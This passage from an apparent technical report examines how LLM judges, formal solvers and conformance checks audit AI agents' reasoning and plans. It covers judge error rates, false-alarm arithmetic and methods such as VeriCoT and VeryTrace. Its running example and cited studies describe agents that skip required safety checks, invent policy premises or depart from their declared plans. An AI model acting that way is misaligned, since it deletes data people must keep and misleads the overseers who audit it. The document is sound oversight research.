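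When applied to agents, the scale can miss a skipped step because it measures whether the text is enough to reach the result, not whether it meets the specification. In the account-deletion example, a reader could follow the plan to a deleted account without any extra reasoning, so the plan could earn a 4 with the hold check missing.

### How well judges find an altered step

Mittal and Arike tested judges on planted faults. They selected 450 solutions from PRM800K in which human labellers had approved every step, with a median length of 13 steps. In each solution, a language model rewrote one step from the middle and left the others unchanged. The new step sounded plausible but no longer followed, for example because "add $19x$" had become "subtract $19x$".

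Three judges then did two tasks. In one, they saw the solution only up to the altered step and decided whether that step followed. In the other, they read the whole solution and named the first step that did not follow. The judges also did both tasks with the original solutions, which showed how often they raised false alarms.

| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step: altered steps flagged | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
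| One step: correct steps flagged | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Whole solution: altered solutions flagged | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Whole solution: exact step named | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |
| Whole solution: correct solutions flagged | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most altered steps, but it also rejected nearly three in ten correct ones. On whole solutions, even the best judge wrongly reported an error in 40.4% of the correct ones. Detection rates of around 90% are therefore weak evidence of accuracy without the false alarm rates. When the judges flagged an altered solution, they tended to name a step before the altered one, possibly because they stopped at the first line that looked suspicious.

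Detection also depended on the kind of step. The altered steps that o4-mini caught contained more mathematical symbols than the ones it missed, which more often used procedural words such as "let" and "substitute". A symbol gives the judge something definite to compare with earlier lines. Altered steps may therefore be harder to catch in agent plans, which consist mostly of prose, though Mittal and Arike tested only mathematics.

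### How well judges notice deleted steps

For the other half of the test, Mittal and Arike randomly deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps. In a 13-step solution, that means removing between one and six of the eight middle steps. The judges scored the remaining solution on the 0-to-4 coverage scale. GPT-4.1 produced the reference scores and was given the original solution and the deleted steps to do so.

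| Middle steps deleted | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 | 3.47 |
| 30% | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 | 3.06 |
| 50% | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 | 2.44 |
| 70% | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 | 2.17 |

With 70% of the middle steps deleted, every judge's average score was still close to 3, the score for a trace that contains most of the reasoning. Each judge gave more than half of these solutions a 3 or higher. The scores also distinguished poorly between more and less complete solutions, since their rank correlation with the reference was at most 0.33 at every level of deletion.

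These results cast some doubt on the high coverage that Emmons and colleagues measured. At the lowest level of deletion, the three judges' average scores were 94% to 98% of the maximum, about the same range as the five reasoning models' scores. An average of 96% is therefore weak evidence that the models included every step, although the comparison doesn't show that they left any out, because the judge and the tasks were different.

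The evidence has limits. Random deletion sometimes removes a line that any reader could supply, in which case a score of 4 is reasonable. No person checked the reference scores, and the model that wrote them was also one of the judges. Mittal and Arike used a single prompt for each task, so better instructions might have helped. All three judges now have stronger successors. The exact size of the inflation is therefore uncertain, but its direction was the same for every judge at every level.

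### Why most flags can be wrong

An auditor who receives a flag wants to know how likely it is to be right. That depends on how common faults are, which the table of error rates leaves out. Let $p$ be the share of steps that are altered, $D$ the detection rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate. The share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{pD}{pD + (1-p)F}.$$

When judging single steps, o4-mini flags 92.0% of altered steps and 10.4% of good ones. If 1 step in 100 is altered, 10,000 steps would include 100 altered ones, and the judge would flag 92 of them. It would also flag about 1,030 of the 9,900 good steps, so only about 8% of its 1,122 flags would be right. DeepSeek-V3.1 detects more altered steps, but only about 3% of its flags would be right.

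If 1 step in 10 were altered, about half of o4-mini's flags would be correct. If 1 step in 100 were altered, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10.4% to about 0.9% for half of its flags to be correct. A judge can therefore perform excellently on a benchmark where half the examples are faulty and still be nearly useless on a well-behaved agent.

Long traces make this worse. If o4-mini checked all 13 steps of a sound solution separately, and its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag at least one step in about 76% of such solutions. But in the example, only 8 of the 8,878 unflagged steps are altered, so the judge is reasonably useful for choosing which steps a person can check last.

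A second check can remove many false alarms. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) prompts the checker to flag a gap only if the argument depends on that step and a competent reader couldn't fill it with standard methods. An independent validator then examines every flag. If the second checker had the same error rates as o4-mini and made its mistakes independently, about 44% of the flags that passed both checks would be right, but 15 altered steps would be missed instead of 8. Real judges make some of the same mistakes, so the gain would probably be smaller.

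### Asking about each required step

Much of the difficulty in detecting missing steps comes from the question the judge is asked. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, deleted a step the calculation needed from worked solutions, then asked four small open models whether the answer followed. The models passed between 78% and 99% of these solutions. Passing them is partly defensible, since an answer can follow even when the reader has to supply a step. But the largest model flagged 29.3% of solutions that contained an invented fact and only 4.7% of those with a deleted step. The judge can examine an invented fact in the text, but it has to reconstruct the argument to notice a deletion.

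Asking a judge directly whether anything is missing doesn't solve the problem. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, planted errors in medical notes and had judges compare the notes with transcripts of the consultations. When a judge gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether the transcript supported the note, it flagged 9.6% of the notes with an omission and 8.9% of the clean ones. When the prompt also asked whether anything important was missing, those figures rose to 40.3% and 31.8%, so most of the increase came from the judge flagging more notes whether or not they had an omission.

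Detection improved when the judge had specific facts to look for. In one method, a model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and a judge then checks the note for each fact in turn. In another, the judge lists the facts and checks the note for them in response to a single prompt.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score, best version | 8.3% | 6.5% |
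| Separate list, then one check per fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that lists and checks | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The gain is real but modest, and both better methods still missed most of the omissions. Fox and colleagues also chose the cut-offs for these two methods after seeing the data. Fox's company, Composo, uses its own judge in production, though that judge also did badly in the test.

An auditor with a specification starts from a better position, because the list already exists and contains only required steps. Keeping other items off the list matters a great deal. One crude version that Fox and colleagues tried checked about 62 facts per consultation, many of which no real note would include, and flagged 98.7% of the clean notes. For the account deletion, the judge needs only six questions, such as "Does the plan check the hold register for this account before deleting it?" The judge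 should answer each with "present", "partial" or "absent" and copy the line that supports its answer. A program can then confirm that the line occurs in the plan.

The answers should stay separate, because a total score would have the same weakness as the single tolerance in Microsoft's Plan Validation. The example plan would score 83% whether it lacked the hold check or only the confirmation message. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) argues that leaving out a safety-critical item should cap the total, whatever else the text contains.

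Averaging step scores also hides bad steps. In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, Advani (2026) had language models grade each step from 0 to 1 and called a trace flawed if its average was below 0.8. By that measure, 50% to 69% of the correct answers from three small models came from flawed reasoning. In one example, a model calculates 15% of 80 by multiplying 80 by 0.2 instead of 0.15, but still reaches the correct answer of 12 because it also gets the product wrong. However, a five-step trace with one step scored 0 and the rest scored 1 averages exactly 0.8, so it passes. The lowest step score would be a safer summary than the average.

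Checking pairs of neighbouring steps, as in the definition of a thought leap, needs no specification. It suits derivations, where each line should follow from earlier ones, but the judge should see everything before a step, since the step may depend on something five lines back. Pairwise checks are much weaker on procedures, where neighbouring steps often don't follow logically from each other. "Take a backup" reads well after "verify identity", and nothing in the transition reveals that a hold check belongs between them. For a plan like this one, an auditor should use the checklist to confirm that the required steps are present and keep the pairwise check for passages where the agent argues for a conclusion, such as why it may proceed despite a hold.

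### Results with newer judges

More recent studies use stronger judges, but they measure different things from C2-Faith, so they can't show how much judges have improved on the error rates it found. In *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), GPT-6 Astra located errors in solutions with wrong answers. A second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, examined 48 of these locations, agreed that 42 contained a real error, and accepted 33 of the 42 proposed repairs. This is encouraging about the errors Astra reports, but no human checked the sample. The check also doesn't cover the errors Astra missed or the false alarms it would raise on sound solutions.

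Finding the error in an agent's record looks harder than finding it in a mathematical solution. *CatchBench* (2026) gave eleven models the records of 126 failed agent runs and asked them to name the decisive mistake. Eight of the models agreed with the human label in 33% to 45% of runs, with GPT-5.5 scoring highest among those eight. The test cut long steps to 1,500 characters, which may have removed some of the evidence.

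Scores for locating errors also need a simple rule to compare against. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), a set of records from AI systems doing scientific tasks, 68.1% of the faulty runs went wrong at the first step, so a program that always names the first step would be right that often without reading anything.

Stronger reasoning can't make up for missing knowledge. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested a step-by-step checker on 21 proofs that experts had already assessed. The checker failed to verify three valid proofs because the underlying model lacked knowledge of the field's conventions, and it accepted some flawed proofs that presented unfamiliar, false mathematics in a rigorous form. A judge similarly lacks knowledge of a company's internal rules, so without the policy on legal holds it can't detect that the twelve-month limit is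 invented.

### Calibrating a judge with planted deletions

Published error rates are therefore a poor guide to how well a judge will do on a particular company's agent. The auditor can measure this directly by removing steps from good traces.

The auditor starts with traces that people have read and found complete, deletes one required step from a copy of each, renumbers the remaining steps so that a gap doesn't reveal the deletion, and runs the judge on both versions. The detection rate is the share of cut traces that the judge flags, and a flag should count only if it names the removed step. The false-alarm rate is the share of intact traces it flags. The auditor should calculate both rates separately for each required step, because a judge may spot a missing backup more reliably than a missing hold check. Replacing steps with altered versions, as Mittal and Arike did, gives the corresponding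 rates for bad steps.

Deleting a step completely is hard. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a medical note, only 71 of 126 attempts passed a check by other models. Most of the rest failed because the fact survived elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. Similarly, a later line in a plan can still mention a deleted step, as in "once the identity and hold checks have passed". The auditor has to remove that mention too, or the test will underestimate the judge. Someone should read the edited traces before the test begins.

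Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge flags 80 of 100 plans with the hold check removed and 6 of 300 intact ones. Its detection rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 2%. If about 1 real plan in 50 lacks the check, then 20 of the next 1,000 plans will lack it. The judge will flag 16 of those and about 20 intact plans, so a little under half of its flags will be right. The company can then decide whether finding 16 gaps is worth the time it takes to read 36 plans, and whether it can accept missing the other four.

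Showing that a judge has a low false-alarm rate requires many intact traces. If a judge flags none of 100 intact traces, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. If 1 trace in 100 is faulty and the judge detects 90% of those, a 3% false-alarm rate would make roughly three quarters of its flags wrong. Lowering the upper limit to 1% takes about 300 intact traces with no false alarms.

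The auditor should also hold back some traces until the prompt and the cut-off are final. Fox and colleagues had an automatic optimiser rewrite the prompt used to check each fact. The version they chose was 5.2 points better than the original at telling flawed notes from clean ones on the notes used to select it, but 2.3 points worse on notes they had held back.

Planted deletions may be easier to find than natural omissions, because a deletion can leave an awkward join, while an agent that never thought of the hold check writes a plan that reads smoothly without it. When Fox and colleagues moved their judges from planted errors to notes from commercial products, none of the cut-offs carried over. The auditor should therefore add any real omissions that people find to the test set, and recalibrate whenever the agent's model or instructions change.

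## Checking reasoning steps with formal tools and evidence

Judges often miss deleted steps because prose can read smoothly across a gap. If someone first translates the reasoning into logical formulas, a program can check whether each conclusion follows from the earlier steps. A missing step then produces an error, such as a conclusion without support, a formula that uses a quantity no earlier step has set, or a step that relies on a result the agent has not reached yet. The program always gives the same result for the same formulas, so most of the risk lies in the translation, which language models usually do.

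### Deriving permission to delete the account

The temporal-logic rules described earlier check the order of events in a log, whereas a derivation checks the agent's argument for acting. Suppose the agent in the account-deletion example writes four lines before it deletes the account:

1. The customer passed the identity check.
2. The backup is complete.
3. The balance is zero, so no approval is needed.
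4. Deletion is permitted.

The letters $v$, $h$, $b$ and $a$ again stand for the identity check, the clear hold register, the backup and the manager's approval. Let $z$ mean that the balance is zero and $p$ that deletion is permitted. With $\lor$ for "or", the company's preconditions for deletion become the rule

$$(v \land h \land b \land (z \lor a)) \rightarrow p.$$

| Line | Formula | Status |
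|---|---|---|
| 1 | $v$ | Premise, confirmed by the log |
| 2 | $b$ | Premise, confirmed by the log |
| 3 | $z$, therefore $z \lor a$ | Premise, confirmed by the log, and a valid conclusion |
| 4 | $p$ | Does not follow |

To test line 4, the auditor uses a solver, a program that looks for a way to make a set of statements all true together. The auditor gives it the rule, the three premises and the negation of the conclusion, $\neg p$. If the solver proved that these could not all be true, $p$ would follow. Instead, it finds that they are all true when $v$, $b$ and $z$ are true and $h$ and $p$ are false. With $h$ false, the rule's condition is not met, so the rule does not require $p$.

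This counterexample also shows that the missing step is the hold check. When $v$, $b$ and $z$ are true and $p$ is false, the rule can be true only if $h$ is false, so $h$ is false in every counterexample. If the agent queries the register and gets the reply "no hold", $h$ becomes a premise, no counterexample remains, and line 4 follows.

The rule has to come from the specification. If a translator reconstructed it from the agent's plan, the rule would also lack $h$, and the faulty argument would pass. A failed derivation shows only that the agent's stated reasons don't justify the deletion. It doesn't establish that a hold exists.

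### Translating prose one step at a time

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) automates this procedure. A language model translates each step into a formula, and the solver Z3 checks whether the step follows from what is already established, contradicts it, or does neither. If it does neither, the model looks for more premises in the question, a source document or common sense, and Z3 checks the step again. The system labels each failed step as contradictory, ungrounded (no suitable premises support it) or untranslatable.

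In one example, a chain of thought concludes that Charlie, born in 2005, qualifies for benefits in 2023. The step "Charlie is at most 18" follows from his birth year only once the model adds a premise about how ages work. The next step, that children of 18 or younger who live with a parent qualify, follows from a broader rule in the source document, which covers children under 21. Without that rule, the step would be ungrounded.

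When Feng and colleagues tested the system on reasoning by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 45.2% of the chains passed on logic puzzles, 25.3% on biomedical questions and 15.2% on tax law. In tax law, 87.0% of the chains that passed had the right answer, compared with 80.0% of all chains and about 79% of those that failed. A failure was therefore very weak evidence that the answer was wrong. Some of the failed chains may have reached the right answer through bad reasoning, but an auditor who investigated every failure would have to read most of the records.

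### A small language for reasoning

In *VeryTrace*, Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026) formalise only part of the reasoning. They translate it into a small language with four kinds of step: assumptions, computations, deductions and the final conclusion. Each step lists the facts and earlier steps it uses, and the translation also tracks the current value of every variable.

The translation has two stages. One model call reads only the task and lists its facts, assumptions, constraints and goal. A second call receives this list together with the chain of thought and writes out the steps. A translator that saw everything at once might drop a constraint because the reasoning had broken it. The system then makes four checks:

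1. **Structure.** A program confirms that every step has the required parts and refers only to earlier results.
2. **Constraints.** The program tests any constraint written as an expression, such as a cell that a robot must never enter. A language model judges the others.
3. **Steps.** The program redoes each calculation and compares the results. A model audits each assumption and deduction, and for a deduction it sees the premises, the claim and the rule of inference that supposedly connects them.
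4. **Conclusion.** A model decides whether the final answer follows from the claims.

If a check fails, the model that wrote the reasoning receives a report naming the faulty step and tries again, for up to five rounds.

Zhong and colleagues tested this on 30 problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, 300 tasks in which a robot must navigate a grid, and puzzles about family relationships. They compared it with ordinary chain of thought and two prompting methods. In Chain-of-Verification, the model writes questions to check its own draft. In Natural Program, it writes deductive steps and checks them against the premises. The table gives the share of correct answers for Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking, the strongest model they tested.

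| Method | Mathematics | Robot planning | Family relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 83.3% | 60.3% | 36.0% |
| Chain-of-Verification | 86.7% | 70.0% | 70.3% |
| Natural Program | 83.3% | 68.3% | 58.3% |
| VeryTrace | 90.0% | 89.3% | 70.0% |

The planning result is strong. In mathematics, VeryTrace solved two more problems than ordinary chain of thought and one more than Chain-of-Verification. On family relationships, it did no better than Chain-of-Verification. The family-relationship percentages all correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 300, although Zhong and colleagues give the test set size as 1,048. Llama 3.3 70B, a weaker model, improved from 8.7% to 36.3% on planning, but the Qwen model did its translating and auditing, so part of that gain may come from the stronger model.

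Replacing the mechanical checks with model audits lowered planning success from 91% to 84% on medium-sized grids and from 82% to 77% on large ones, with 100 tasks of each size. The program handled only 2.8% of the computation checks on family relationships, compared with 80.7% in mathematics.

All these scores measure whether checking and retrying leads to better answers. An auditor also needs to know how well the system detects faults. Zhong and colleagues measured this on school mathematics problems from ProcessBench, a collection of solutions with labelled errors. VeryTrace accepted 9.7% of the faulty solutions and rejected 11.4% of the sound ones. If 1 solution in 100 were faulty, only about 7% of the solutions it rejected would be faulty, so formal checks do not remove the false-alarm problem that judges have.

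### Testing an agent's claims about code

Formal tools suit code well, because programs already have an exact meaning. Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, set two conditions for a correct explanation. The agent's claims must be true of the code, and the claims must be enough to establish the conclusion:

$$\text{code} \Rightarrow \text{claims} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{claims} \Rightarrow \text{conclusion}.$$

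They tested only the second and left the first for future work.

Their first test used 20 real bugs in which a program reads a variable that has never received a value. An agent explained each bug five times, and a language model turned the explanations into facts in Datalog, a logic programming language. An explanation passed if its facts satisfied

$$\exists x\,\exists y:\ \text{uninitialized}(x) \land \text{flow}(x,y) \land \text{use}(y),$$

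which means that some variable $x$ has no initial value, its contents flow to $y$, and the program uses $y$. An explanation that never says how the contents reach $y$ lacks the middle fact, so the proof fails.

A human expert judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid, but the checker proved only 18 of them, mainly because the translation often left out facts from the explanations. Merging the facts from five translations raised the number proved to 36, which covered 13 of the 20 bugs. The checker proved none of the 12 invalid explanations. A newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave 27 proofs from a single translation.

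In the second test, the agent judged whether two pieces of code did the same thing. It was wrong on 8 of 20 pairs, and the checker caught 6 of those errors. In one pair, the first version stored a size after requesting memory and the second stored it before, so the stored values differed if the request failed. The agent had assumed that other code would deal with the difference.

The checker caught six of the eight errors, but it answered "not equivalent" for 17 of the 20 pairs, and a program that always gave that answer would have caught the same six. Unlike such a program, the checker also confirmed three of the agent's six correct claims of equivalence while rejecting all six false ones. It rejected one of the other correct claims because the programmer had replaced one kind of branching statement with another, a change that the checker's vocabulary could not represent precisely enough.

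### Asking what evidence the agent had

Much of an agent's reasoning concerns facts that it finds out during the task, such as the contents of a document. Yuan and colleagues therefore ask whether the evidence available to the agent at each step supports that step. Their method, SAVER, is based on a support score between 0 and 1,

$$\Gamma(s_l \mid x, H_l, E_l),$$

where $s_l$ is the step, $x$ is the task, $H_l$ is the earlier reasoning and $E_l$ is the evidence available by then, such as tool results. A step counts as unsupported if it scores below 0.5. Timing matters, because if the agent writes "there is no hold" and queries the register two steps later, the reply cannot support the earlier claim.

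SAVER first has the model write four versions of its reasoning under different instructions, such as starting from assumptions or from evidence. It picks two that differ in structure and has the model audit them for missing assumptions, unmet preconditions, unjustified inferences, circular reasoning, contradictions and overgeneralisation. For each fault, the model identifies the step and specifies what would count as a repair. It edits only the faulty steps, and the audit repeats for up to ten rounds before the agent commits to an answer or stores the claim in memory. In one case, the agent estimated that an arena had between 3,500 and 4,000 seats and settled on 3,700. The audit rejected the guess, and the repaired reasoning used the exact number from a retrieved document.

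On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining sources, 27.4% of Llama 3.1 8B's reasoning steps were unsupported with ordinary chain of thought and 9.1% with SAVER. On the harder MuSiQue questions, the shares were 37.6% and 19.7%. But the same audit directed the repairs and produced these scores, so they partly measure how well the model learned to pass that audit.

The repair stage barely changed accuracy. Without repair, 37.6% of steps on HotpotQA were unsupported and 44.0% of answers matched the reference exactly. With repair, 9.1% of steps were unsupported and 43.7% of answers matched. Either the answers did not depend on the repaired steps or many of the flagged steps were harmless. All the tests used question answering and models with at most eight billion parameters, so they don't show whether the method would stop an agent from taking a damaging action.

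An auditor can use the central test without the rest of the system by checking whether an earlier log entry supports each factual claim that an action depends on.

### When the translation hides the gap

A translator that fills in missing assumptions can hide the fault the auditor is looking for. VeryTrace prompts its translation model to add any assumptions that the reasoning relies on. For the account deletion, the model could add "no legal hold exists". The later audit checks whether each assumption is consistent with the task, and this one would pass because the customer's request mentions no hold. The derivation would then succeed. Sistla and colleagues similarly tell their model to use the code to fill in missing links in an explanation. This helps to explain a bug, but it prevents the auditor from testing whether the original explanation was complete.

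Merging several translations adds to the risk. Sistla and colleagues consider merging sound in practice because each run only adds missing facts, and they expect the formal checks to catch inconsistencies. But their rule for uninitialised variables only requires certain facts to exist, so an invented fact can complete a proof but never block one. Their tests did not compare the facts with the code.

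Feng and colleagues' system adds premises and lists them. Only 0.6% of the tax-law chains passed without this stage, compared with 15.2% with it, so nearly every pass depended on premises the model had supplied. The list is useful to an auditor. If "no legal hold exists" appears on it with no source in the log, the auditor has found the skipped check.

Like a temporal-logic formula, a translation can be well formed but wrong. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) cites a test on 303 logic problems in which 87% to 99% of the translations compiled, but compiling doesn't establish that a translation has the right meaning. It also cites a 2022 result in which a model that was strong for its time, but much weaker than today's, translated only 38 of 150 statements perfectly.

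Even a perfect translation can start from a false premise. If the translator accepts the agent's invented rule that a hold lapses after twelve months, $h$ follows from the date of last year's hold and $p$ follows from $h$. Each inference is valid, but the agent deletes records the company must keep. The auditor can prevent this by accepting a premise only if it cites a log entry or a clause in the company's policy.

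Some reasoning has no useful formal version. "The customer seems to understand the consequences" can be represented by a single letter, but then the solver can check only how the agent uses the claim. *Safe* (2025) turns steps in mathematical solutions into statements for the proof checker Lean and lets the translating model mark steps that Lean may be unable to handle. An auditor should record such steps as unchecked, because counting them as passed would make the reasoning look better supported than it is.

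### Remedies and their cost

Keeping the translator's first stage away from the reasoning requires one extra model call. In VeryTrace, this separation led to one more correct answer out of 30 in mathematics but slightly lower accuracy on family relationships (69.3% compared with 70.7%). It protects the constraints stated in the task, but the second stage can still add a convenient assumption.

Another language model can also judge the added premises. In tests by Feng and colleagues, the judge rated 87% to 96% of the premises attributed to a source as supported by it, and 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises as acceptable. These figures are encouraging, but they depend on that model's judgments.

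Another remedy is a round trip, in which a model translates the formula back into ordinary language and someone compares the result with the original. An added assumption about holds would then appear as a sentence the agent never wrote. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) cites work by Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett on using such round trips to verify and repair translations. Each round trip adds at least one more translation and a comparison.

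Training can reduce the computation needed to work with a solver. Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sequent-Prover*, trained models to write formulas, read the solver's feedback and correct their mistakes. The average number of solver calls fell from 4.10 to 2.52, and the text processed per attempt fell from about 19,000 tokens to 12,700.

This extra work adds up in long sessions. The number of checks in VeryTrace grows in proportion to the number of steps, and every failed round requires a new translation. SAVER writes four versions of the reasoning before its audit begins. A company would do better to reserve formal derivations for irreversible actions, where it can write the rule by hand once and have a program take the facts directly from the log. The program could check the account deletion without a language model, using only the rule and the log entries for the identity check,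 the hold register, the backup, the balance and any approval.

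## Comparing the plan with the actions taken

An agent can write a plan that contains every required step, justify each one, and then do something else. An auditor can detect this by matching entries in the action log to steps in the plan. A program can do the matching without a language model if someone has decided beforehand which entries count as which step. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the agent may be skipping work it should have done or reacting sensibly to something it has just learned.

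This kind of comparison is older than language models. Researchers in process mining, who study business processes through their event logs, call it conformance checking. A program compares the log with a model of the process and reports where they differ. The model can be a flowchart, which lists the permitted paths, or a set of rules, which permits everything it doesn't forbid. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) adapt the rule-based approach to agents and credit DECLARE, a 2007 framework that used temporal logic over finite traces.

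### Turning a log into a sequence of phases

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a scaffold in which a language model fixes reported bugs in real software. SWE-agent's standard instructions give a four-phase plan: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it, and validate the patch. A program labelled each logged action using fixed rules.

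| Phase | Actions that count |
|---|---|
| Navigation (N) | Inspecting files and directories |
| Reproduction (R) | Writing or running a new test before any edit to the application's code |
| Patch (P) | Editing the application's code |
| Validation (V) | Writing or running a new test after an edit |

The same command can count as reproduction or validation, depending on whether an edit came before it. Running the repository's existing tests is not part of the standard plan.

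Two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand, the first of each phase in 80 runs, without seeing the program's labels. Agreement among the three sets of labels was 0.99 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Since 320 actions is four per run, every sampled run apparently contained all four phases. The test therefore shows that the program recognises a phase when it is present, but it is weaker evidence of how the program handles runs with a missing phase, where it might mistake an ambiguous action for that phase.

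### Scoring phases, order and extras

Let $\Phi$ be the set of phases in the plan, $m$ their number, and $A$ the set of phases that appear in the log. Phase compliance is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out at least once:

$$PPC = \frac{|\Phi \cap A|}{|\Phi|}.$$

For order compliance, $i_k$ is the position in the log where the plan's $k$-th phase first appears. The program finds the longest selection of these positions that increases from left to right and divides its length by the number of planned phases:

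$$POC = \frac{\mathrm{LIS}(i_1, \ldots, i_m)}{m}.$$

Phase fidelity falls when the agent does kinds of work that the plan doesn't mention, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the three:

$$PPF = \frac{|\Phi|}{|\Phi \cup A|}, \qquad PC = (PPC \cdot POC \cdot PPF)^{1/3}.$$

Liu and colleagues describe a run in which the agent inspected files for three steps, edited the code at step 4 and submitted a patch that did not fix the bug. It skipped reproduction and validation, so phase compliance is $2/4 = 0.5$. The two phases it carried out first appear at steps 1 and 4, in the right order, so order compliance is also $2/4 = 0.5$. It did nothing outside the plan, so fidelity is 1. The overall score is $(0.5 \times 0.5 \times 1)^{1/3} \approx 0.63$.

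In another failed run, the agent carried out all four phases but started with reproduction. Listed in the plan's order, the phases first appeared at positions 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing subsequence is 1, 8, 10, which covers three of the four phases and gives an order compliance of 0.75 and an overall score of about 0.91.

Skipping a phase lowers the overall score twice, because it reduces both phase compliance and order compliance. Repeating a phase has little effect on the score, because only the first appearance counts. An agent that patches, tests, patches again and submits the second patch untested still scores 1.

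The overall score gives every step equal weight. If the account-deletion agent plans all six steps and skips one, phase and order compliance are both $5/6$ and the overall score is about 0.89, whichever step it skips. If the agent leaves the hold check out of both its plan and its actions, it scores 1 against its own plan and 0.89 against the specification.

### Which phases agents skip

Liu and colleagues ran four models, GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, on 497 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports. All but Devstral-small tended to skip reproducing the bug. DeepSeek-V3 almost never added phases that weren't in the plan, with a fidelity of 0.99, but it often omitted phases or did them out of order. DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least closely. Devstral-small carried out the phases in order but lost points for doing extra work.

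Much of that extra work was running the repository's existing tests, which GPT-5 mini also did often. Liu and colleagues consider running these tests good practice and conclude that the standard plan is incomplete. A low fidelity score can therefore result from a fault in the plan.

When the plan was removed from the instructions, the models followed habits acquired in training. Devstral-small still mostly navigated, reproduced, patched and validated. GPT-5 mini followed part of the sequence, often without reproduction, and the DeepSeek models largely went straight from navigation to patching. An agent can therefore score well on compliance because the plan describes what it would have done anyway.

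### Whether following the plan helps

Compliance was higher in runs that fixed the bug than in runs that didn't, but the difference was statistically significant for only two of the four models, Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5 mini complied less in its successful runs, though not significantly. It tended to skip reproducing the bug when the bug was easy and the bug report already contained most of what it needed, and it followed the plan more closely on hard bugs. Difficulty affected both its compliance and its success, so comparing its successful and failed runs cannot show what effect following the plan had.

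The experiments with altered plans are better evidence of cause, because the researchers changed the instructions and kept the models and problems the same. All four models fixed fewer bugs without the plan. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, and large for DeepSeek-R1, which had followed the plan least. The plan apparently helped that model in some way that the compliance score doesn't capture. These experiments measure the effect of giving an agent a plan, not the effect of following it.

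Agents generally did worse with an incomplete plan than with no plan. When the plan omitted reproduction, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced bugs less often than they did without a plan, and they fixed notably fewer. This matters to anyone who writes a specification, because leaving out a step can lead an agent to skip it even if it would have taken that step unprompted. GPT-5 mini also did much worse under a plan without validation. DeepSeek-R1's collapse under the altered plans involved a different problem. Without the reproduction phase, it wrote its tool calls as plain text in 349 tasks, and the scaffold couldn't run them.

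Adding sensible steps did not reliably help either. When the researchers asked the models to run the existing tests at the start and end, the two models that already did so changed little, while DeepSeek-V3 fixed fewer bugs, possibly because long test output early in the run distracted it. Asking for a closing summary made almost no difference, except that DeepSeek-R1 again produced malformed tool calls.

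Repeating the standard plan every five steps was the simplest change and the most useful. All four models fixed more bugs with these reminders, but compliance rose only for DeepSeek-V3 and stayed about the same for the others. The reminders may work more by keeping the agent on the task, as Liu and colleagues suggest, than by restoring skipped phases.

Chance accounts for some of the smaller differences. When the researchers ran the standard plan three times, the outcome was the same each time for only 58% to 81% of the problems, depending on the model. With bug reproduction moved to after the patch, DeepSeek-V3 fixed 196 bugs instead of 191, but its success rate on the problems with stable outcomes fell from 38.3% to 38%.

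The benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, is another weakness. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026 because some of its problems had appeared in models' training data and some of its tests reject correct solutions. A model that has memorized a fix doesn't need to reproduce the bug, so skipping that phase may reflect memorization rather than carelessness. The flawed tests may also have caused some successful runs to be counted as failures. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiments on SWE-bench Pro, whose designers tried to avoid overlap with training data, and found compliance 13% lower on average. But they could use only 31 of its problems, because the models failed nearly all the rest.

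### Plans that agents write for themselves

SWE-agent's plan comes from its developers. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) instead asked the model to write its own plan. They then passed that plan as text to an ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses one action at a time. They tested three models on four benchmarks: simulated household tasks (ALFWorld), website tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena), and SWE-bench Verified.

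The paper's checker first removes lines of the plan that don't call for an action. It then uses rules written for each benchmark to match each remaining step with a logged action of the same kind on the same target, and looks for a set of matches in the plan's order. The agent can take extra actions in between, so if the plan says to take a mug from the countertop and the agent visits two countertops before finding it, the plan still counts as followed. If even one step has no match, the whole plan counts as not followed. The checker doesn't check whether an action succeeded.

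The table gives the percentage of runs that kept the plan, for all runs and by the number of steps in the plan.

| Benchmark | Model | All runs | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 27.4 | 36.7 | 21.4 | 0.0 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 23.7 | 36.5 | 9.5 | 1.2 |
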